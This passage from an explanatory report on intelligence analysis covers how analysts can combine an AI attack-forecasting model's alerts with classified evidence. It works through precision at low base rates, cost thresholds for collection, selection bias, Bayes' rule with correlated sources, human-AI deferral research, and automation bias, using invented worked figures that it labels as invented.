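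A forecast gives the second sensor much less to go on. The radar has detected something moving at a known point, while the model has detected nothing and its forecast covers a whole district for a week. Unless people have agreed otherwise, they may treat a model's alert as a tip and ignore it. A service could set a rule in advance, for example that every alert that passes the first check gets one satellite image within 48 hours. That would also prevent arguments about each alert during the forecast week. Doctrine allows urgent requests after planners have issued their list of tasks, but a request needs a higher priority the closer the mission is.

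One image may lead to further collection. The UK Ministry of Defence describes a chain that starts with possible enemy radio activity. Long-range images then show whether anyone is in the area, radar tracks movement out of it, and a video camera identifies what is moving. With a forecast, the chain starts before any sensor has picked up a sign.

Collection may show signs of preparations, show no signs, or produce nothing usable. Analysts have to distinguish the last two, because a photograph obscured by cloud doesn't show whether a depot is empty. A clear photograph of an empty depot lowers the probability of an attack, but how much depends on how far the militia would have needed the depot to carry one out.

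Finally, the analyst records what she decided. The ministry requires staff to record decisions on urgent requests for use in later reviews. For a model's alerts, the record should also include decisions not to collect, because otherwise nobody could tell afterwards whether the analysts' first check removes false alarms or real warnings. An entry might read: "Northern district, 20%, no data fault, not next to active fighting. Asked for a count of trucks at the depot by Thursday. Image on Wednesday: three trucks, the usual number. No further collection." Someone should add the outcome a week later.

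### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the service reviews 1,000 past district-weeks, or two weeks of forecasts for the 500 districts. (All figures here and in the next two parts are invented.) Attacks occurred in 20 of them, in line with the base rate of 2%. The model raised an alert before 80% of the attacks and in 8% of the district-weeks without an attack.

| | Attack | Quiet week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
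| Alert | 16 | 78 | 94 |
| No alert | 4 | 902 | 906 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The precision, or share of alerts that were correct, is 16 out of 94, or about 17%. The same result comes from the rates:

P(attack | alert) = (0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.98) = 0.17

With 49 quiet weeks for every week with an attack, an 8% false alarm rate produces almost five false alarms for every correct alert. In a calmer country, where attacks occur in 0.2% of district-weeks, a model with the same two rates would have a precision of 2%. If attacks occurred in 10% of district-weeks, its precision would be 53%. Analysts therefore cannot apply one country's precision figure to another, or a violent year's figure to a quiet year.

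The alerts are still useful for directing collection. 16 of the 94 alerts were correct, while 94 district-weeks picked at random would be expected to include about two attacks. But an analyst who reported every alert as a coming attack would be wrong five times out of six.

Overall accuracy, like the overall Brier score, is a poor guide when attacks are rare. The model was right in 918 of the 1,000 cases, while never raising an alert would have been right in 980.

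### When a look is worth its cost

Whether 17% is high enough depends on what the service would do about it. Let p be the probability of an attack, c the cost of a step, L the harm that a timely warning would prevent, and d the chance that the step leads to such a warning if an attack is coming. The step is worth taking when its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

p × d × L > c, or p > c / (d × L)

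The table sets L at 1,000 units and applies the rule to four steps. For the evacuation, d is the chance that it prevents the harm.

| Step | Cost (c) | Chance that it works (d) | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite image of the depot | 20 | 50% | 4% |
| Drone over the district for three days | 100 | 80% | 12.5% |
| Urgent meeting with a human source | 250 | 50% | 50% |
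| Evacuating the town | 600 | 100% | 60% |

A 17% probability easily justifies the satellite image and just justifies the drone. It does not justify the evacuation or the meeting, which could endanger the source. However, an image of a crowded depot could raise the probability enough to justify the meeting, so it makes sense to use the satellite and the drone first.

Without the model, even the satellite image would not be worth its cost. Photographing all 1,000 district-weeks would cost 20,000 units and prevent 10,000 units of harm by detecting half of the 20 attacks in time. Photographing only the 94 district-weeks with alerts would cost 1,880 units and prevent 8,000 units of harm.

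The same rule helps developers set the probability at which the model raises an alert. Lowering that probability catches more attacks but adds more false alarms.

| Setting | Attacks with an alert | False alerts | Precision of all alerts | Precision of the added alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 20 | 33% | – |
| Middle | 16 | 78 | 17% | 9% |
| Loose | 19 | 294 | 6% | 1.4% |

A satellite image is worthwhile when an alert has more than a 4% chance of being correct. The loose setting is unacceptable despite its overall precision of 6%, because only 1.4% of the alerts it adds to the middle setting are correct. The service would take 219 more images to cover three more attacks. The 64 alerts that the middle setting adds to the strict one are worth imaging, since 9% of them are correct.

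For a more harmful kind of attack, with L at 5,000 units, an image would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.8%, and the loose setting would then be the best of the three.

No service can put an exact number on L, and many people would object to measuring lives in the same units as satellite time. But any threshold implies a comparison between the two, even if nobody has written it down. A service that refuses to photograph a depot when the forecast chance of an attack is below 20% is acting as if preventing the harm of an attack were worth only ten satellite images.

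In practice, the threshold often depends on how much collection capacity is available. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, collection managers work down a ranked list until capacity runs out, and the remaining requests go unmet. Photographing one target can therefore mean giving up another, which is a greater loss during a crisis elsewhere. Managers can sometimes reduce this loss by combining tasks. An aircraft on its way to an important target may be able to cover several minor ones. Managers can also assign extra tasks to a sensor with spare capacity, though the ministry warns against relying on this for anything essential.

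### Finding the attacks that had no alert

The four attacks without an alert are harder to learn about. Analysts will hear about a car bomb in a city even if no satellite was overhead, and can count it as a miss, but an attack on a remote village may never reach the press. Some models also forecast events that the people involved want to hide, such as a weapons delivery. The service's own collection may be the main record of events like these.

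If the service directs classified collection only at places where the model has issued an alert, the model will seem better than it is. Suppose there are 20 attacks, and 16 of them (80%) followed an alert. Collection confirms all 16, and the press reports two of the other four. The records then contain 18 attacks, and the model appears to have caught 89% of them. If the press reports none of the other four, the model appears to have caught every attack. This is a selection problem, because the model's alerts affect which attacks are recorded and can be used to test it. The mountain district had a similar gap because journalists could not get there, but here the gap comes from the service's choice of where to collect.

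Retraining can make the problem worse. Suppose two districts each have attacks in 4% of weeks, and the press reports half of the attacks in each. The model happens to rate one district slightly higher, so analysts direct collection there and find the attacks the press missed. The records now show attacks in 4% of weeks in the first district and 2% in the second. A new version of the model trained on these records will rate the first district as twice as dangerous, and analysts will direct even more collection there.

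The usual reviews would probably miss this. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests questions to ask after each mission, such as whether it met its objectives and whether another sensor would have done better, but none of the questions covers places where nobody looked. The ministry does recognise that the traditional way of combining reports has a related weakness, because it suits known gaps but not "unknown unknowns".

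Its preferred solution is to pool data from all sensors before anyone decides what is relevant. Most platforms record more material incidentally than they collect for their assigned task, and staff delete or never use most of the incidental material. A drone on its way to the northern district may film two districts without alerts, using almost no extra resources. This material is worth checking for missed attacks, but it cannot show how common they are, because the places along a drone's route are not typical of other places.

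To estimate that, the service has to check a random sample of places without alerts. When misses are rare, this takes many checks. Four of the 906 district-weeks without an alert had an attack, or about one in 226. A random sample of 50 would include 0.22 of them on average and would have an 80% chance of including none. If the service checked a new sample of 50 every two weeks, it would make 1,300 checks in a year and find about six missed attacks, enough for a rough estimate.

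A year with no finds would also put an upper limit on the attack rate. When n independent checks find nothing, the true rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). For 1,300 checks, that limit is about 0.23%, or roughly two attacks in 906 district-weeks. This assumes that a check always reveals an attack. If checks reveal only half of attacks, the limit doubles.

At 20 units an image, the sample of 50 checks costs 1,000 units every two weeks. Following up the 94 alerts costs 1,880, so the sample increases total spending by more than half. Even if its images came early enough to give warning, they would prevent only about 110 units of harm on average, so almost all of the 1,000 units is spent on learning about the model.

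To take less sensor time from other work, the service can delay checks that only test the model until the forecast week is over. Burned buildings will still be visible then, so staff can run these checks when sensors have spare capacity. They should draw the random list of places first and record any they fail to cover. Otherwise the sample will gradually fill up with places that are easy to photograph.

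The other way is to check more often where analysts suspect a blind spot. Suppose 100 of the 906 district-weeks are in mountains with few journalists, and three of the four missed attacks are there. The service could make 25 checks in the mountains and 25 elsewhere. It would then find 0.78 missed attacks on average instead of 0.22. To estimate the total, it has to count each find according to how likely the check was:

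estimated missed attacks = Σ 1/πᵢ

Here πᵢ is the chance that the service would check the place where it found attack i, and the sum covers all the attacks found. A mountain district-week has a 25% chance of a check, so an attack found there counts as four. Elsewhere the chance is about 3%, so an attack found there counts as 32. A single attack found outside the mountains would change the estimate greatly, so the service needs many rounds before it trusts the result. It should not drop the checks outside the mountains to save money, because only they could reveal a blind spot nobody suspects.

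Random checks are also difficult to protect. A photograph of a district where nobody expects trouble will always be near the bottom of a list ranked by urgency. Under the British rules, staff carry an unmet request forward to the next planning cycle, where it would rank too low again. Someone senior has to reserve a share of collection for these checks and keep it reserved during a crisis, when people are most tempted to take it back.

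### Whether the alert should include an answer

Developers also have to decide how much to include in an alert to the analyst. It could only flag the northern district for a closer look, or it could add a conclusion, such as "attack likely, warn the garrison".

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, from the business schools INSEAD and Wharton and the University of Pennsylvania, compared similar options in a chess experiment. Their article summarises the experiment, which Poulidis lists among his working papers as *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). About 300 players from 55 countries took part, from amateurs to professionals, and 36 held official master titles.

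The players competed in full games under three conditions. In some games, an AI tool gave what the researchers call an action signal, which showed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it gave an attention signal, which marked the same moments as important without suggesting a move. The rest had no AI help. An attention signal resembles a cue, while a player who follows an action signal without checking it is using the tool as an oracle.

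Action signals, which showed players the best move, helped most at the critical moment. Attention signals also improved the move, but by less. On the moves that followed, when players were on their own again, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide after an action signal, but played better after an attention signal. Both kinds of signal gave better results than no help.

Poulidis and colleagues call the later decline the "uncharted waters" effect and attribute it to reduced effort and a break in the player's train of thought. *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, an INSEAD Knowledge article, quotes one player who admitted to getting lazy and trusting the signals without calculating.

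Another possible explanation is that the program's move leads even an attentive player into a position that is too difficult for them. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, point out that a strong program chooses its best move on the assumption that equally good moves will follow, and a human player may not find them. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare players who were given a move with players of the same strength who found it themselves. If both groups struggled afterwards, the difficulty of the position would be the cause.

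Attention signals gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of action signals. Weaker players gained less from attention signals and often needed more explicit help, since a flag is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to look for. But *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, a separate chess experiment, found that players ignored too much of the good advice they received, and that weaker players lost more by sticking to their first idea. For a new analyst, a sensible compromise might be an alert that comes with questions to investigate but no conclusion.

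Even the experts benefited more from being given the move than from a flag, so the results do not show that flags are better overall. Poulidis and colleagues recommend action signals when speed matters more than reflection, as when a pilot has seconds to avoid a collision. An intelligence service might apply the same reasoning to incoming rockets, but a forecast for the next seven days usually leaves analysts time to think.

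The case for flags over answers is stronger in intelligence work than in chess. The chess tool's recommended moves were highly accurate, but the conclusion "attack likely" would be wrong for 83% of the alerts in the example. A mistaken flag uses up a satellite image and an analyst's time, whereas a mistaken conclusion could reach a commander.

We cannot learn from chess how analysts would respond to those false flags. The tool marked moments that were critical, so the players had little reason to start ignoring it, while an analyst who has followed up ten alerts and found nothing might well stop looking carefully. Chess players can also see the whole board, so a flag can only prompt them to think harder, whereas the main purpose of a cue in intelligence is to prompt new collection. Analysts may also never find out whether an attack was coming, while a chess player soon learns how the game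 ended.

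## Combining a model's output with classified and other evidence

Once the collectors have reported back, the analyst must decide how far the new evidence should move her estimate. In the invented example, 16 of the 94 alerts came before an attack, so an alert alone implies a 17% chance of an attack. Suppose a listening post then overhears a militia commander in the northern district telling his men to move. This evidence raises the probability of an attack, and the analyst can use Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, to calculate by how much.

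### From 17% to 67%, or down to 8%

The rule is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if an attack is coming than if none is:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | attack) / P(evidence | no attack)

Suppose operators have overheard an order like this before 60% of past attacks and in 6% of quiet weeks. (These figures are invented, like the others about the district.) The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.06, or 10. The odds before the intercept are 16 to 78, or 0.205. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of 2.05, which is a probability of 67%.

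Counting cases gives the same result and is easier to check. If there were ten times as many alerts, 160 of the 940 would be followed by an attack and 780 by a quiet week. The operators would overhear an order before 96 of the attacks and in about 47 of the quiet weeks, so an attack would follow 96 of the 143 intercepts.

If the operators listen all week and hear nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.94, or 0.43, and the probability falls to 8%. It doesn't fall to zero because the operators overhear no order before 40% of attacks.

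Silence has this effect only if the operators would have heard an order. Suppose they could listen for only half the week and would therefore hear half as many orders, before 30% of attacks and in 3% of quiet weeks. An order they hear still has a likelihood ratio of 10, but silence now has a ratio of 0.70 / 0.97 and lowers the probability only to 13%. If nobody was listening, the probability stays at 17%. A report of "nothing heard" is therefore of little use unless the collectors also state when they were listening.

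The 17% already reflects how rare attacks are, so the analyst shouldn't lower it again for that reason. If the service has checked that the model's individual probabilities are well calibrated, she can start from the 20% that the model gave the northern district. The intercept then raises the probability to 71%.

### When the intercept repeats the news

Now suppose a newspaper reported fighters gathering in the district, and the model raised the alert because of it. The man on the radio had read the same report and was passing it on. He would have done so whether or not an attack was coming, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 17%. An analyst who multiplied the odds by 10 would count the newspaper report twice.

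To avoid this, she has to ask how probable the second piece of evidence is once she already has the first:

likelihood ratio of the second = P(second | attack, first) / P(second | no attack, first)

Often the overlap is only partial. The 6% in the first calculation was an average over all 980 quiet weeks, about 59 of which had an intercept. Suppose 31 of those 59 were among the 78 quiet weeks with an alert, because the news that set off the alert also set people talking on the radio. The rate in those 78 weeks was then 40%, and the analyst should use that rate instead of 6% when the model has issued an alert. The likelihood ratio is then 0.60 / 0.40, or 1.5, and the intercept raises the probability from 17% to only 24%.

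Two sources can also be dependent when neither draws on the other. A military exercise, for example, produces both radio orders and full truck depots. Suppose satellite images show a full depot before half of all attacks and in a quarter of quiet weeks. If analysts treated such an image as independent of an intercepted order, it would raise the probability of an attack from 67% to 80%. But if most quiet weeks with an intercepted order are exercise weeks, the depot may be full in 45% of those quiet weeks, and the image then raises the probability only to about 70%.

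### Tracing reports to a shared origin

Circular reporting happens when the same claim reaches an analyst by different routes and looks like independent confirmation. For example, a local journalist might write that fighters are gathering, and the model might raise an alert after processing the article. A policeman reads the article and mentions it to one of the service's human sources, and a partner service sends a report quoting the policeman as "a local official". The analyst has an alert, a human-source report and a foreign report, but all three come from one article and at most one eyewitness.

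A forecasting model can cause circular reporting. If an intelligence service responds to an alert by asking a partner about a possible attack in the north, the partner learns that someone is worried. The partner may then ask its own contacts, and weeks later the service may receive a report of "growing concern" that began with its own question. If the press covers that concern, the coverage may also raise the model's next forecast.

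The analyst can look for shared origins by tracing each item back to the original person or sensor, noting the date and whether the person saw the event or only heard about it. Reports that contain the same misspelt place name or the same odd numerical estimate probably have a common source. She should ask the developers which articles the model had processed by Monday. Collectors often hide a source's identity even from analysts, but they may be able to confirm that two reports come from the same person without naming him.

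She then gives each origin one likelihood ratio, however many reports it produced. Rerunning the model without the article also helps. If the forecast for the northern district falls from 20% to 4%, the alert depends almost entirely on one journalist, and checking his story is probably the best use of collection. If it falls only to 18%, an error in the article would matter much less.

When many items of evidence depend on one another, software can keep track of the links. *Individuals vs. BARD* describes a project that uses Bayesian networks and was funded by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. In a Bayesian network, arrows lead from causes to effects, and each link has a probability. A network for the northern district could have arrows from "exercise" to both the radio order and the full depot, so the software would not count the two as unrelated signs of an attack.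 But an analyst still has to know that exercises happen and add them to the network.

### Merging the model with an analyst's verdict

It takes time to work through the evidence item by item, so a service may prefer to merge the model's probability with the analyst's overall verdict. An earlier example did this with a 20% forecast and an analyst who predicted an attack, and arrived at 60%. The method comes from Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*. In symbols, the merged probability of outcome y after the analyst makes call h is

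P(y | h, model) = c(h | y) · f(y) / Σ c(h | y′) · f(y′), where the sum is over all possible outcomes y′.

Here f(y) is the model's probability for y, and c(h | y) is how often the analyst has made call h when the outcome was y. The formula is Bayes' rule with her call as the evidence. She predicted an attack before 60% of attacks and 10% of quiet weeks, so her prediction of an attack has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the odds of one from the model's 0.25 to 1.5.

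Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of images. On the first, the error rate was 4.6% for people, 6.1% for the model and 2.9% for their combined predictions. On the second, the rates were 10.0%, 11.1% and 6.6%. As few as ten labelled images were enough to estimate the quantities the method needs. An intelligence service would need many more cases, because more than 80% of random samples of ten district-weeks would contain no attack.

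The formula assumes that, among cases with the same outcome, the model's probability doesn't help predict the analyst's call. Kerrigan and colleagues doubt this ever holds exactly, though the dependence seemed fairly weak in their own data. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the assumption causes problems when the model is very good and the person has the same information. Suppose 20% is the true probability given all the open reporting, and the analyst has read only that reporting. Her call adds no information, so the probability should stay at 20%, but the formula raises it to 60%.

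Their experiments agree with the proof. They merged 28,997 image classifications by 145 people with the predictions of a model whose calibration they varied, and the best-calibrated version never gave the best merged predictions. It did give the best merged predictions for skin lesions, when the model had only the image and a simulated expert had only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location.

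This suggests that an intelligence analyst should make her judgment from the classified evidence alone, before she sees the forecast. Cueing makes that difficult, because an alert has led her to look at the district. If she can't judge independently, the service should at least estimate her error rates from cases in which she had also seen an alert.

### What the merged probability leaves out

Even when the model and the analyst are independent, the merged probability can lose some of what the analyst knows. Calibration depends on how the cases are grouped, and the model and the analyst usually group them differently. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the merged forecast can stay calibrated for the model's groups but, under fairly general conditions, is not calibrated for the person's.

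The 100 district-weeks from the first example show why. The model gives each a 20% chance of an attack, but the chance is 64% in the 25 where the analyst hears an order to move and about 5% in the other 75. Nalisnick and colleagues assume that a person predicts an event with the same probability she assigns to it, so the analyst predicts an attack in 64% of the weeks with an order and about 5% of the rest.

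| Analyst's call | Weeks with an order | Weeks without an order | Attacks that follow | Merged probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 16 | 4 | 10.5 out of 20 | 52% |
| Quiet week | 9 | 71 | 9.5 out of 80 | 12% |

The merged forecast is always 52% or 12%, although the true chance is always 64% or 5%. The forecast is off because the formula receives only her one-word prediction, not the uncertain judgement behind it. The error is largest in the nine weeks when she heard an order but predicted a quiet week, which the formula puts at 12% instead of 64%. If she had predicted an attack in every week she heard an order and in no others, the formula would have recovered the 64% and the 5%.

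In a simulation where a person and a model had separate information, the merged forecasts were perfectly calibrated for the model's groups but off by an average of 14 percentage points for the person's groups. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest collecting several predictions from the same person, or training the model to also be calibrated for the person's groups. An intelligence service can more simply ask the analyst what she heard and put that into Bayes' rule directly.

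Nalisnick and colleagues cite a proof by Peng and colleagues that any fixed rule for merging two calibrated forecasts, apart from trivial rules, can give a result worse than either forecast alone.

### Why software cannot reliably decide when to defer

Instead of merging the model's output with an analyst's judgment, software can assign each case to one or the other. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, describe a self-driving car that gives control to the driver only when the driver is likely to do better. To choose, the software needs a well-calibrated estimate of how often the person would be right in that kind of case.

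But even a perfectly calibrated estimate can lead to bad choices if the person has information the software lacks. In the earlier delegation example, the software could not detect when the analyst had intercept coverage, so it gave every case to the model. That included the half with coverage, where she is right 87% of the time and the model 80%.

Nalisnick and colleagues show that the software's task gets harder as the person becomes more skilled. When an analyst draws finer distinctions between cases, the software must also draw finer distinctions to identify the cases where she does better. If it could identify all of them, she would hardly be needed.

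Software that assigns cases to a forecasting model may not have access to the classified evidence about them. If it runs on an unclassified network, it can't detect that an intercept exists. On a secret network, access rules may still hide a sensitive source from it. Evidence can also arrive after the software has given the case to the model.

In the example, flagging the cases with intercept coverage, then sending those to the analyst and the rest to the model, would raise accuracy from 80% to 83.5%. But an adversary could learn from a list of flags which districts the service can listen to, so the list would need as much protection as the intercepts. The service could instead let analysts take back any case from the model. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that combining forecasts is a more natural choice than delegation when the person knows a lot that is unavailable to the system.

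Software could also try to learn from experience when to defer to analysts. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns how accurate a language model is in different situations, using expert feedback that arrives late and covers only some cases. Intelligence services face both problems. They may wait months to find out what a militia was planning, and if the software rarely sends analysts a type of case, it will learn little about how well they handle such cases.

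### Structured techniques and unaided judgement

Most analysts don't calculate likelihood ratios. Structured analytic techniques are step-by-step methods for organising evidence and reducing bias. American law has required their use since 2004, and training courses in several countries teach them. The best-known technique is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The analyst puts the hypotheses in the columns of a table and the evidence in the rows, then rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis. She adds up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis, and the one with the least evidence against it ranks first.

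ACH makes analysts consider alternatives, but it has no step for the starting probability of each hypothesis. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that its results will differ from those of Bayes' rule when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others. This is the case after an alert, when a quiet week is almost five times as likely as an attack. ACH also ignores the strength of supporting evidence. A hypothesis with four strongly supporting items and one strong contradiction scores worse than a hypothesis with no strong support and one weak contradiction.

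Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British analysts. Half had just been trained in ACH and used it, while the other half worked however they liked. All of them read about a man from a fictional region with four tribes. They learned how large each tribe was and how common 12 characteristics were in each, then estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe.

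The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but on average they added up to 177% for the analysts using ACH and 154% for the others. The ACH group's estimates were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the others, though this difference could be due to chance. Analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising which characteristics were useful evidence, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate.

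ACH doesn't seem to help people notice overlapping evidence either. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020) describes an experiment in which people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. This is like counting the newspaper story twice in the northern district example.

A second argument for structured techniques is that they counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Dhami, Belton and colleagues ran two studies on this, reported in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*. In the first, with 161 participants, the ACH table did not reduce the bias, but a table with the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns did. In the second, most of the Dutch analysts weighed evidence for and against each hypothesis and considered its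 credibility. Analysts' unaided judgement may therefore be better than the training courses assume.

Formal updating also has a mixed record. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) tested a short lesson in drawing trees of counted cases, like the 940 alerts above, on 43 Canadian trainees. Trainees often confuse the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, as in concluding from "80% of attacks had an alert" that an alert means an 80% chance of attack. After the lesson, the share of trainees whose probabilities consistently added up to 100% rose from 54% to 83%. But the study had no control group, the trainees took the second test immediately, and both hypotheses always started out equally likely, so the problems left out base rates.

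In *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) compared analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with a method that breaks Bayes' rule into separate steps. Neither made people more accurate or better at handling correlated evidence. Knowing the correct formula does not seem to be enough, so it is probably safest for analysts to supply the inputs and look for overlaps between them while software does the multiplication. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) similarly recommends that analysts know enough about formal methods to recognise the type of problem and talk to a specialist.

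### Adjusting and averaging estimates

The largest improvements in the British experiment came from adjusting and averaging the analysts' estimates after they had finished. Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, which reduced the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted estimates of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%, and groups of two or three gave most of the benefit of averaging. They found that averaging random numbers reduced the error about as much, so the smaller error alone is not evidence of collective insight. But larger groups of analysts also ranked the four tribes more accurately, while larger sets of random numbers did not.

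Averaging analysts' estimates helps when they have read the same evidence, but combining separate evidence requires Bayes' rule. If two analysts read the same intercept, and one estimates 60% and the other 74%, their average of 67% cancels out some of the error in their readings. But suppose both start at 17% and read different, independent intercepts, each with a likelihood ratio of 10. Each analyst would move to 67%, and the average would still be 67%. Using Bayes' rule to apply both ratios gives 95%.

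Statisticians sometimes compensate for this by pushing an average further from 50%. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* compared 21 ways of combining expert estimates and found that a method of this kind outperformed most of the others. It also warns that the benefit depends on the averages usually being on the right side of 50% already. When the analysts have all read the same report, pushing their average towards certainty also double counts that report.

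### When the likelihood ratios are guesses

Critics can object that nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a secret source. A service may have overheard a certain commander only five times, or a human source may have reported only once and may be lying. Putting "60%" and "6%" on such evidence can make a guess look like a measurement. Some people also doubt that a unique event can have a probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, note the reply that every event is unique in some way, so the answer depends on which cases one compares it with.

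Some evidence supports the narrower objection. Analysts commonly grade a source's reliability from A to F and the credibility of its information from 1 to 6. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) describes a test in which analysts converted these grades into probabilities that the information was accurate. The less the two grades matched, as when a reliable source provided doubtful information, the more the analysts disagreed. Two analysts could therefore derive very different likelihood ratios from the same graded report.

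But analysts who avoid numbers still have to decide how much weight to give the evidence. If an analyst starts at 17%, hears the intercept and concludes that an attack is more likely than not, she has in effect used a likelihood ratio of at least 5. If she writes that ratio down, a colleague can dispute it.

She can also use a range when she doesn't know the exact figure. Suppose operators might overhear an order before anything from 40% to 80% of attacks, and in anything from 3% to 20% of quiet weeks. Starting from 17%, an intercept would then give these probabilities of an attack:

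| Orders overheard in quiet weeks | Before 40% of attacks | Before 60% of attacks | Before 80% of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 73% | 80% | 85% |
| 6% | 58% | 67% | 73% |
| 20% | 29% | 38% | 45% |

The result depends far more on how often the commander gives such orders in quiet weeks than on how often he gives them before attacks. Quiet weeks are plentiful, so the service can estimate the first rate by searching its archive. That rate also affects which actions are justified. In the earlier example, an urgent meeting with a human source was worthwhile above a probability of 50% and an evacuation above 60%. If the commander gives such orders in 20% of quiet weeks, neither is justified. If he gives them in 6%, the meeting is justified in every column and the evacuation in two of the three.

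The analyst can also work backwards from a probability to how strong the evidence would have to be. The intercept would need a likelihood ratio of about 5 to raise the probability to 50%, and a little over 7 to raise it to 60%. An experienced linguist may be quite sure that the true ratio is above 5, even if they can't say whether it is 8 or 12.

The starting probability also needs a range. With only 94 alerts, the model's true precision could plausibly be from 11% to 26%. A likelihood ratio of 10 then gives a probability between 55% and 78%, even if the ratio is exactly right.

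Ranges are also guesses, and an analyst can set them too narrowly. Deception is the possibility people most easily leave out. If there is a 5% chance in any quiet week that the militia would broadcast a false order to mislead listeners, the likelihood ratio cannot be higher than 20, however clear the recording is. A single intercept on that channel could then raise a starting probability of 17% to about 80% at most. To go higher, the analyst would need evidence that the militia could not fake with the same broadcast, such as an image of the depot.

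## When analysts trust a model too much or too little

An analyst can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far an intercept should move her estimate, but the result also depends on how much weight she gave the model's forecast at the start. The same analyst can make two opposite mistakes in choosing that weight. Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting a model's advice even when it is better than the alternative.

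### Wrong alerts and misleading silence

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a wrong output, which is called an error of commission. The analyst would make this error if she reported the alert for the northern district as a coming attack even though operators had listened all week and heard nothing. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. A colleague might leave new photographs of a southern district unopened because the model gives the district a 1% chance of attack, and so miss the militia loading its trucks.

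Other professions make both kinds of error. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist directed pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three-quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist. In another study, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulation. In simple cases, wrong advice from the software led to 33.3% more omission errors and 65.8% more commission errors than with no software.

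Experience does not reliably protect people from trusting a model too much. Wrong AI advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though the less experienced ones followed it more often. More experienced pilots made more omission errors, in which they missed problems that an automated aid had not flagged.

A model's good record can make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review in which Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors from over-reliance when an automated aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

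For a model of rare attacks, this makes the absence of an alert more dangerous than an alert. In the invented example of 1,000 district-weeks, 902 of the 906 without an alert were quiet. An analyst who ignores every place without an alert is right 99.6% of the time, and each quiet week strengthens the habit, so she could easily come to trust the absence of an alert too much. She could also easily come to trust alerts too little, because 78 of the 94 were false.

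### Failing to look and failing to believe

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias by what a person does with contrary evidence. An analyst with weak bias follows the system without checking evidence that is within easy reach, for example by never opening the report from the listening post. An analyst with strong bias has seen the evidence and follows the system anyway. She reads that the operators heard nothing, works out that the probability should fall to 8%, and still writes 20% because that was the model's forecast.

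The remedy depends on the kind of bias. A rule that she must open the report would help with weak bias, but not with strong bias, where she already has the evidence. Neither label fits an analyst who has ten minutes for 500 districts, because Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. That analyst needs more time or fewer districts.

Their main example of strong bias comes from an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI help. In 67 of the 560 estimates with AI help, the expert switched to a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. The switch improved the estimate in 29 cases and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in the other 38. Time pressure did not make these mistaken switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

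The pathologists may have been behaving sensibly. An expert who is unsure of her own estimate has good reason to defer to a tool with a better record, even though she will sometimes be wrong to do so. Jovchevski and colleagues argue, however, that trust is excessive whenever it exceeds what the system can do, no matter how unsure the person is. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system has data on few applicants with irregular incomes, but who accepts its score for such an applicant because it is usually right. Their argument is convincing when the person knows of a specific weakness, as an analyst would from a written record of where the model performs poorly. It is less convincing for the pathologists, because the experiment did not measure how confident they were.

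When a model gives probabilities, a single case can't show whether an analyst trusted it too much or too little. If she stays at the model's 20% and the event doesn't happen that week, she may still have trusted the model too much. An intelligence service has to compare her estimates with the model's over many cases and know which evidence she had seen.

An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues suggests that people may go against their own reading of the evidence simply because advice is labelled as coming from an AI. Participants looked at another player's past choices and then decided whether to cooperate with him. Among those who thought he was very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as AI recommended it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

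### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

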